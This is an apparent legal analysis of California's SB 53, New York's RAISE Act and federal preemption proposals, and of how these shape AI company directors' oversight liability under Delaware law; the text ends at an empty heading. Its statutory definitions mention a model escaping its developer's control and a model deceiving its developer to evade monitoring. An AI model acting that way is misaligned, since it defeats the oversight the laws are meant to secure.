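# Federal Preemption Threats to State Frontier AI Laws and the Oversight Duties of AI Company Boards

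## The state laws, the board's duty and preemption in brief

State frontier AI laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the government. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge such laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Lawmakers have also drafted bills that would override them, including one in the House, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one in the Senate,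 outlined in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Their directors must oversee whether the company obeys the law, and stockholders can sue them if they abandon that duty in bad faith. The board of such an AI company must therefore treat SB 53 and the RAISE Act as binding from the day each takes effect, even while the federal government tries to displace them. A draft bill does not displace a state law, and an order telling agencies to challenge a statute leaves it in force until a challenge succeeds. It is much less clear how doubt about a law's survival affects the directors' own risk of liability. That depends on what the statutes require and on why Delaware judges care so much whether a risk is a legal one.

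### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The two laws now read almost alike, though they did not at first. New York's legislature replaced the original RAISE text with a new one, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries of RAISE from 2025 therefore describe a law that never took effect. This account follows the enacted California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

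Both laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which will include any model on general sale.

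Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

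The laws rely mainly on one document, the frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models it runs only in-house. Another is internal governance, meaning how the company makes sure its staff follow the rest of the framework. Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies check the results.

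A company may also loosen its framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not break a commitment that is still in the framework.

The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure:

- Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, listing things like intended uses and restrictions. A large one adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
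- A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead about compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.
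- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Most of these involve actual harm, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, counts even if nobody gets hurt, provided that the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The differences lie in timing and enforcement.

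| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
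| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Disclosure filing as a condition of operating | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years; $1,000 a day for a missing filing or uncorrected false information |
| Safety staff's reports go to directors | At least quarterly | No such provision |

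These are small sums for the companies concerned. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The main penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties without a matching fine. Penalties do apply per violation, though, and a board can no longer assume that enforcement is theoretical. The California attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalties under SB 53, has shown that he will take a frontier developer to court. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

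As of early December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for most of a year. When the governor signed it, DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gave its start date as January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act is still weeks from taking effect, but a large frontier developer that wants to operate in New York on the first day needs a compliant framework and a disclosure statement on file by then.

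Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditors check whether a company follows its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi and colleagues see the three state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The second description fits California and New York better, because a company that builds one compliance program around New York's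 faster deadlines will satisfy most of California's law too.

### The oversight duty

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets stockholders sue for penalties, but stockholders can sue directors for breaching their oversight duty. This is called the Caremark duty, after the 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision that established it. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006 and revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), usually called the SolarWinds decision, sets out how the three decisions relate.

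Directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any system for reporting and controlling risk, or by having a system and consciously failing to monitor it. In practice, the second usually means ignoring a red flag, a warning that the company may be breaking the law. In *Marchand*, which involved the first kind of claim, stockholders of an ice cream maker alleged after a listeria outbreak that the board had no system for overseeing compliance with food safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go forward.

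Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, and most claims fail at this step. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from damages for careless decisions, even grossly negligent ones. Nearly every large company has such a clause, but it cannot cover bad faith. *Stone* therefore requires proof that the directors knew they were not doing their job. An earlier Delaware case, about the Walt Disney Company, gives the working definition. A director acts in bad faith by intentionally pursuing a purpose other than the company's interest, intending to violate positive law (enacted or judicially declared law that binds the company), or intentionally failing to act despite a known duty.

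Procedure makes oversight claims even harder to win. The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. To take over the claim, stockholders must plead specific facts, before any trial, showing that the board could not judge it impartially, for instance because at least half of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who decided SolarWinds, remarked that oversight claims are easy to think up after any corporate disaster but remain among the hardest to get past a motion to dismiss.

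### Why breaking the law is different from taking a risk

SolarWinds sold network management software to large companies and government agencies. Russian hackers inserted malicious code into its updates, which reached up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40 percent. Stockholders alleged in their complaint that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. One committee heard one briefing on it, and the follow-up never happened. The company also used the password "solarwinds123" for part of that time.

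The judge took all this as true and dismissed the case. He found that the two committees in charge of cyber risk were real and working, and that the directors could not have ignored the password in bad faith because nobody had told them about it. He also found that the company had broken no positive law. The stockholders pointed to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it concerned what companies must disclose to investors and did not set rules for managing cyber risk. They also pointed to a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange, but nothing showed that it was binding.

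He reached this result while accepting that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for a company like SolarWinds, a phrase *Marchand* had made famous. *SolarWinds* suggests that even when a board badly handles a risk central to the company, a court can still find poor judgment rather than bad faith. Some readers had taken *Marchand* to mean that a board must answer for whatever risk matters most to the business.

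A violation of law changes this partly because directors have no discretion over whether to obey the law. They may not knowingly cause the company to break it, even at a profit (the legality duty). Deciding how much risk to take, by contrast, is the board's job, and a judge looking back after a disaster is badly placed to say that it took too much. Under the opinion, how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a business decision "absent statutory or regulatory obligations". A statute also helps a plaintiff prove the directors' state of mind. Disney's definition depends on a known duty, and it is far easier to show that directors knew of a duty when a legislature has written it down with penalties attached.

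Delaware courts also look for a connection between the board's conduct and the company's injury. That connection is usually direct when the company itself breaks the law. It was weak in SolarWinds, and in an earlier case about a data breach at the hotel chain Marriott, because outside criminals harmed the companies.

The Vice Chancellor said he could imagine an extreme case of liability for ignoring business risk, and Delaware courts have repeatedly left open whether such liability is possible. But as of his 2022 decision, no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for ignoring business risk alone.

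### How a statute changes a risk's category

Before 2026, catastrophic AI risk was in roughly the same position as cybersecurity risk at SolarWinds. It was grave and plainly central to the business, but the standards for managing it were largely voluntary. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks as a best practice. The statute then made the practice compulsory for large developers, whereas the stock exchange's cybersecurity guide had remained voluntary.

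Suppose that thieves copy a large developer's unreleased model weights. The company's published framework called for regular security checks, but staff had stopped doing them and the board had never asked about any of it. In 2025 the directors would have had the SolarWinds defense that criminals did this and that how much to spend on security was the board's decision. In 2026 the company would also have broken the law by failing to comply with its own framework. A stockholder can now describe the board's silence as a failure to oversee legal compliance, the kind of claim that succeeded in *Marchand*. The small fine scarcely matters, because stockholders would be suing over what the episode cost the company, which neither statute caps.

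However, only part of the risk becomes a compliance matter. The statutes cover whether the company follows its framework, whether that framework is complete, and the company's disclosures and incident reports. They do little to regulate how demanding the framework should be. If the company in the example had never committed to regular checks, the missing checks would look much more like a business decision. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write less demanding commitments, and it is probably the weakest point in any argument that SB 53 turned AI safety as a whole into a compliance matter. The requirement to cover ten subjects, including weight security, limits how much a framework can leave out. New York also asks developers to describe their approach "in detail", and its new office can consider additional reporting requirements.

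SB 53's internal reporting rules also bear on bad faith. A large frontier developer must give its safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any director a report accuses. The SolarWinds directors escaped liability partly because bad news never reached them. Under SB 53, a warning from an AI company's safety staff should reach the board within months, and a director who receives it and does nothing has ignored a red flag. If the company never passes the reports on, the company itself has violated the statute.

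Directors are not liable for every violation by their company. If a company violates SB 53 but its board has a working compliance system and acts on what it learns, the board should defeat an oversight claim. A law-firm note on SolarWinds, published by JD Supra, advised directors whose companies face binding cybersecurity rules to make sure that someone oversees compliance with them. Large AI developers now face binding rules too, at least while the state laws remain in force.

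### What preemption means

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above state law when the two conflict. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not make or enforce laws on a subject, and court disputes are then mainly about how broadly that wording applies. In implied preemption, the statute has no such wording, but courts find that federal regulation fills the field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, that a company cannot obey both laws at once, or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. SB 53, a state law, contains an express clause that applies to local governments, preempting any city or county rule from 2025 onward that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

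Each state allows its reporting office to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead. This option is separate from preemption because the states offer it voluntarily. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it has violated state law.

SB 53 also provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The RAISE Act has no such clause, but this makes little difference because the Supremacy Clause applies whether or not a state acknowledges it. The words "to the extent" matter more, because they allow for partial preemption. SB 53 is also severable, so a federal law that displaced only its incident-reporting rules could leave the framework duty in place, and a board would still have to oversee that part of the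 statute. The clause takes effect only when federal law actually preempts the statute, so the possibility that Congress may pass such a law does not trigger it.

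## What Congress has proposed and how each text would treat the state laws

Congress has considered several texts but has enacted nothing that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The first text, in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law without adding federal rules in their place. The House bills of 2026 would replace developers' state duties with similar federal ones. Directors would need to know the details, because one of the bills would end the state duties up to a year before its main federal duty begins, and its wording may not apply to the existing state laws at all.

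### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium, during which no state could "enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce. The bill exempted criminal penalties, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like anything else. It did not exempt documentation requirements specific to AI, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither governor had signed yet when the House voted. Because the moratorium barred only enforcement, states could still have passed AI laws and the governors could have signed these two, but neither state could have collected a penalty until 2035.

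The Senate could not pass the moratorium in that form because Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only 50 votes instead of the usual 60 but allows only provisions with a direct effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). His first version would have shut states that regulate AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). A later version applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Under that version, California could have kept SB 53 fully enforceable by declining the money.

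Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a critic of the plan, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states protect children online and artists' voices, as long as their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The exemptions did not cover catastrophic risk, so a state that took the money would still have had to suspend a law like SB 53. Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) expressed doubt that the change would satisfy critics, who by then included 17 Republican governors. Within about a day, Blackburn herself called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to CFO Dive, and joined the Democrats in an amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons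 proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

That vote is weaker evidence about frontier AI laws than its margin suggests. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Blackburn objected on behalf of children and musicians. A senator who voted to protect those laws could still vote to displace a narrow set of rules for the largest AI developers, and the later drafts try to win over such senators.

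### The defense bill and the White House framework

House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to enact preemption, hoping to attach it to the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts provisions that would struggle alone. The leaders gave up in early December without putting a text to a vote. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the same month.

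On March 20, 2026, the White House followed with a legislative framework recommending that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and keep states from regulating the development of AI models. States would keep their general powers, including those to prohibit fraud and protect children. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers directly, so a statute that followed the framework would probably displace most of both.

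### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed proposal to replace the state laws, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have prohibited states from "crafting or enforcing" laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It therefore covered both making and enforcing laws, unlike the 2025 moratorium.

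The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize", rather than "preempt", SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It lists only two provisions that the draft would "preempt", a California rule on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. The distinction makes little legal difference, because the section with "Federalization" in its title preempts any state law specifically targeting AI model development, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the language could preempt all three frontier laws.

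The draft would have changed little in a large developer's daily work because it used California's $500 million revenue threshold, framework requirement, and deadlines for reporting incidents (15 days) and imminent danger (24 hours). It added outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, protection for whistleblowers, and fines of up to $1 million a day that state attorneys general could also seek.

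The draft would have preserved general laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and state rules on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model. Developers owe a transparency report when they deploy a model, and many safety incidents happen after that. California might therefore have argued that it could still enforce its rules on transparency reports and incident reporting, though the sponsors clearly meant federal law to take over both.

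The three-year limit would also have mattered to boards because preemption does not repeal a state law. Unless Congress had extended the bar or the states had repealed their laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have become enforceable again once the bar expired, and companies would have been subject to both the state and federal versions.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within days, the White House and Blackburn were working on a separate package that combined preemption with child safety and protections for artists. A Blackburn spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this as a sign that the Obernolte-Trahan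 draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It dropped the workforce and education chapters and kept the part on catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

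- A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model above the same computing threshold that the states use. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, pay for an independent compliance audit every year, register with the Commerce Department and report on the risks of models it uses internally.
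- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains such a standard. If a developer misses it, the verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not directly fine the developer for missing the standard. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

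The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Violating either order carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and a person who does so willfully risks ten years in prison. Ordinary violations of the reporting rules carry a penalty of up to $1 million. In both cases each day counts as a separate violation, so a company could owe much more than under SB 53, which has a flat maximum of $1 million per violation.

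Two other changes would make the federal duties more demanding. Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which would limit how little a company could promise. The definition of a reportable incident is broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. For example, unauthorized access to model weights is enough, whereas under SB 53 it must lead to death or injury.

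### What section 9 would displace

Under section 9(b), the preemption clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The clause has no end date. States keep general laws that do not target AI developers, most rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases.

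The bill's effect on existing state laws depends heavily on the word "new". If it means obligations that a state creates after the Act passes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive untouched. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the bill in roughly those terms, writing that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws" (FAI). The word could also mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case a state duty would survive where it matches the Act and be preempted where it goes further. The sponsors want neither result. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three existing laws as examples.

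A court would start with the bill's words and give limited weight to a summary from one member's office. The word "enforce" supports the sponsors' reading. A clause aimed only at future laws would hardly need it, because a state that cannot adopt a law has nothing to enforce. But if the clause covers every law on these subjects, the word "new" is redundant. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new", and a company that wants certainty should lobby for that change.

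If the sponsors are right, most of the state duties go. The table compares them with their federal counterparts.

| State duty | Under section 9(b) as the sponsors read it | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Goes | Same duty, one year after enactment |
| Follow that framework | Unclear | Same duty, one year after enactment |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Goes | Similar duty, from enactment |
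| Report critical safety incidents | Goes | Within 72 hours, through a channel that Commerce has 180 days to set up |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Goes | Normally every three months, through a similar channel |
| File a disclosure statement (New York) | Probably goes | Annual filing, one year after enactment |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably goes | Covers only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
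| Pass safety staff's anonymous reports to directors (California) | Probably stays | None |

The second row matters most to directors, as the example of the stolen model weights showed. Section 9 covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, but does not list compliance with a framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of these, the bill names only transparency and incident reporting as subjects closed to the states. A dispute over whether states can still enforce compliance could go either way. California could argue that it may still penalize a company that breaks its framework, even if it may no longer make the company publish one. The company would answer that SB 53 creates a single duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one document, that the compliance part cannot stand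 alone, and that Congress has taken over the whole duty.

California's internal reporting channel is the SB 53 provision most likely to put a warning in front of directors, and also the one most likely to survive preemption. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person". A company that passes its staff's warnings to its own board is not disclosing anything in the ordinary sense, though a lawyer could argue that a director is an "other person". The Act also drops the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft.

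If section 9 covers the existing state laws, the bill would also create a gap of up to a year in which neither state nor federal law required large developers to publish a framework. Section 9 would apply on the day the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. Very large developers would have even longer to hire a verifier, until a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for clients.

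The federal bill would permanently end the framework duty for some companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years counts as large in California but not under the federal bill. Section 9 protects every AI developer from state obligations, including those too small to have federal ones. Conversely, a developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a federal framework that neither California nor New York requires.

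### What the companies, states and safety groups want

No large AI company defends the state laws as a permanent arrangement, but the companies disagree about what should replace them. OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. By September 2026 it was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would also support some state legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One reason, given in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, is that the company sees early signs that AI is speeding up its own development and thinks governments will need a clear view of what the most advanced systems can do. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models in 2025,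 largely to avoid conflicting rules.

Anthropic opposed the original moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast, and that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The company later pushed for a Senate draft to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions. Those disagreements put the draft on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk. As reported, neither disagreement was about overriding state law.

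State officials have objected mostly to losing power without getting anything in return. State senators and attorneys general warned in open letters that the 2025 plan would take away the states' right to regulate and leave technology companies unaccountable, according to *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws* (eWeek). That argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would let a state attorney general opt in to receive the reports and sue for the federal penalties. However, the state could not strengthen the rules it enforced, and a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's suit.

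In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI risks do not stop at state lines. They also promise developers one clear standard in place of a patchwork. This is only a moderately convincing argument against the California and New York laws, since one compliance program already covers most of what they require. The argument would be stronger if other states passed versions that conflict.

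Safety and consumer groups split over the FRONTIER Act, mainly because of section 9. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, came to support the bill because its preemption now covers only the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to the Office of Lori Trahan.

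Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also found the bill an improvement but objected to the preemption clause. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that preemption would be immediate and permanent, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The group also fears that loose drafting could preempt state laws on AI harms to patients and consumers. The timing objection is hard to rebut from the bill's text, but Congress could easily fix the problem by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

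### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On November 19, 2026, four months after introducing the FRONTIER Act, Trahan proposed floor preemption instead. A floor is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. Section 9 would displace stricter state laws too.

It is hard to predict how SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fare under a federal floor set at the level of the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill is stricter on audits and daily fines. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York does, while California allows 15 days. California is stricter about what must reach the board. Both states also forbid developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, while the bill forbids them only in transparency reports. A judge who compared whole statutes might find the federal one more protective and displace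 both state laws entirely. Comparing one duty at a time would preserve the stricter state provisions and displace the rest. A workable floor would have to specify which comparison applies.

It would also have to name someone to make it. Existing federal laws do this in at least two ways. The federal medical privacy rules leave "more stringent" state laws in force, and courts usually settle disputes over which laws qualify. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set stricter emission standards for new cars but must get a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency before enforcing them.

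The difference between the two models matters to a board because a state law that looks more protective stays in force until a judge rules otherwise if courts decide, but has no force under a waiver system until the agency approves it. If the Commerce Department were the agency, an administration hostile to state AI laws could also refuse or delay approval. If Congress doesn't specify who decides, the courts do by default.

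### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not come to a vote in the House. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it expires and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Senate's main effort is a draft by Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Stan reported on September 14 that the senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, and that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government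 experts. The senators had not published the text by then, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would override all of SB 53 or only part of it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

Congress usually finishes the annual defense bill in December, so it is the obvious place for a late preemption clause, as it was in 2025. Such a clause would have to become law within weeks to preempt the RAISE Act before that act takes effect on January 1.

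The midterm elections make a bare moratorium much less likely from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The new majorities offer the state laws less protection against a bill that would replace them, because two Democrats, Trahan and Klobuchar, have both worked on texts that would override SB 53. Trahan's move toward a floor after the election suggests she expects her party to ask for more. But a floor that left the stricter state provisions standing would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump has ordered his agencies to challenge such state laws.

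## What the executive branch has done and the limits of its power

While Congress debated legislation, the executive branch tried to displace state AI laws with its existing powers. Executive Order 14365 directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for ways to preempt their laws. By early December 2026, these efforts had not changed any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the federal government appears not to have challenged either law in court. The order could not displace either law by itself, because a president cannot override a state statute without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

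### From the leaked draft to the signed order

The order first became public as a leaked draft in November 2025. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) judged that the approach would have far less force than legislation. The draft attacked Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage people because of traits like race or sex. It also attacked SB 53, which it did not name but described as a "complex and burdensome" California law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The White House then delayed the order amid opposition from many in Congress, including Republicans (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

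The version that President Trump signed on December 11 dropped the sentence about California. The signed order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes only Colorado's law. It is also somewhat narrower than the draft, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in general. The signed order limits those challenges to laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also requires the Commerce Department to look for "onerous" laws but does not define "onerous."

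California gained little from these changes because the order kept two instructions from the draft that closely fit SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties. Commerce must list laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The law firm Baker Botts named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the order might affect.

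| Section | Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a review that identifies onerous state laws and refers some to the task force | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Deny certain broadband money to states with onerous laws | March 11, 2026 |
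| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider making other grants depend on a state's not having, or not enforcing, a conflicting AI law | None |
| 6 | FCC | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
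| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The White House framework of March 20 was the recommendation to Congress that section 8 of the order called for. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI from that recommendation, but not laws on catastrophic risk. The exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so they do not limit the lawsuits or the grant conditions.

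### The missing Commerce review

Much of the plan depends on Commerce's list. Section 5(a) denies money only to states whose laws Commerce has identified, and the FCC's 90 days do not start until it has done so. Commerce missed its deadline. The law firm Jenner & Block (2026) noted in May that the review had still not come out, and there is no reliable sign that it has appeared since. There is therefore no official finding that SB 53 or the RAISE Act is onerous.

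Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in February asking him to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law on a list of state laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The list would have identified states for the task force to sue and for Commerce to penalize, but it would not have relieved any developer of a duty.

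The money at stake comes from the broadband program that Senator Cruz tried to use in 2025. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, which are not needed for building networks and which JD Supra's *March 2026* put at about $21 billion nationwide. As of mid-June, the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state over its AI laws, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

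### The task force and Colorado

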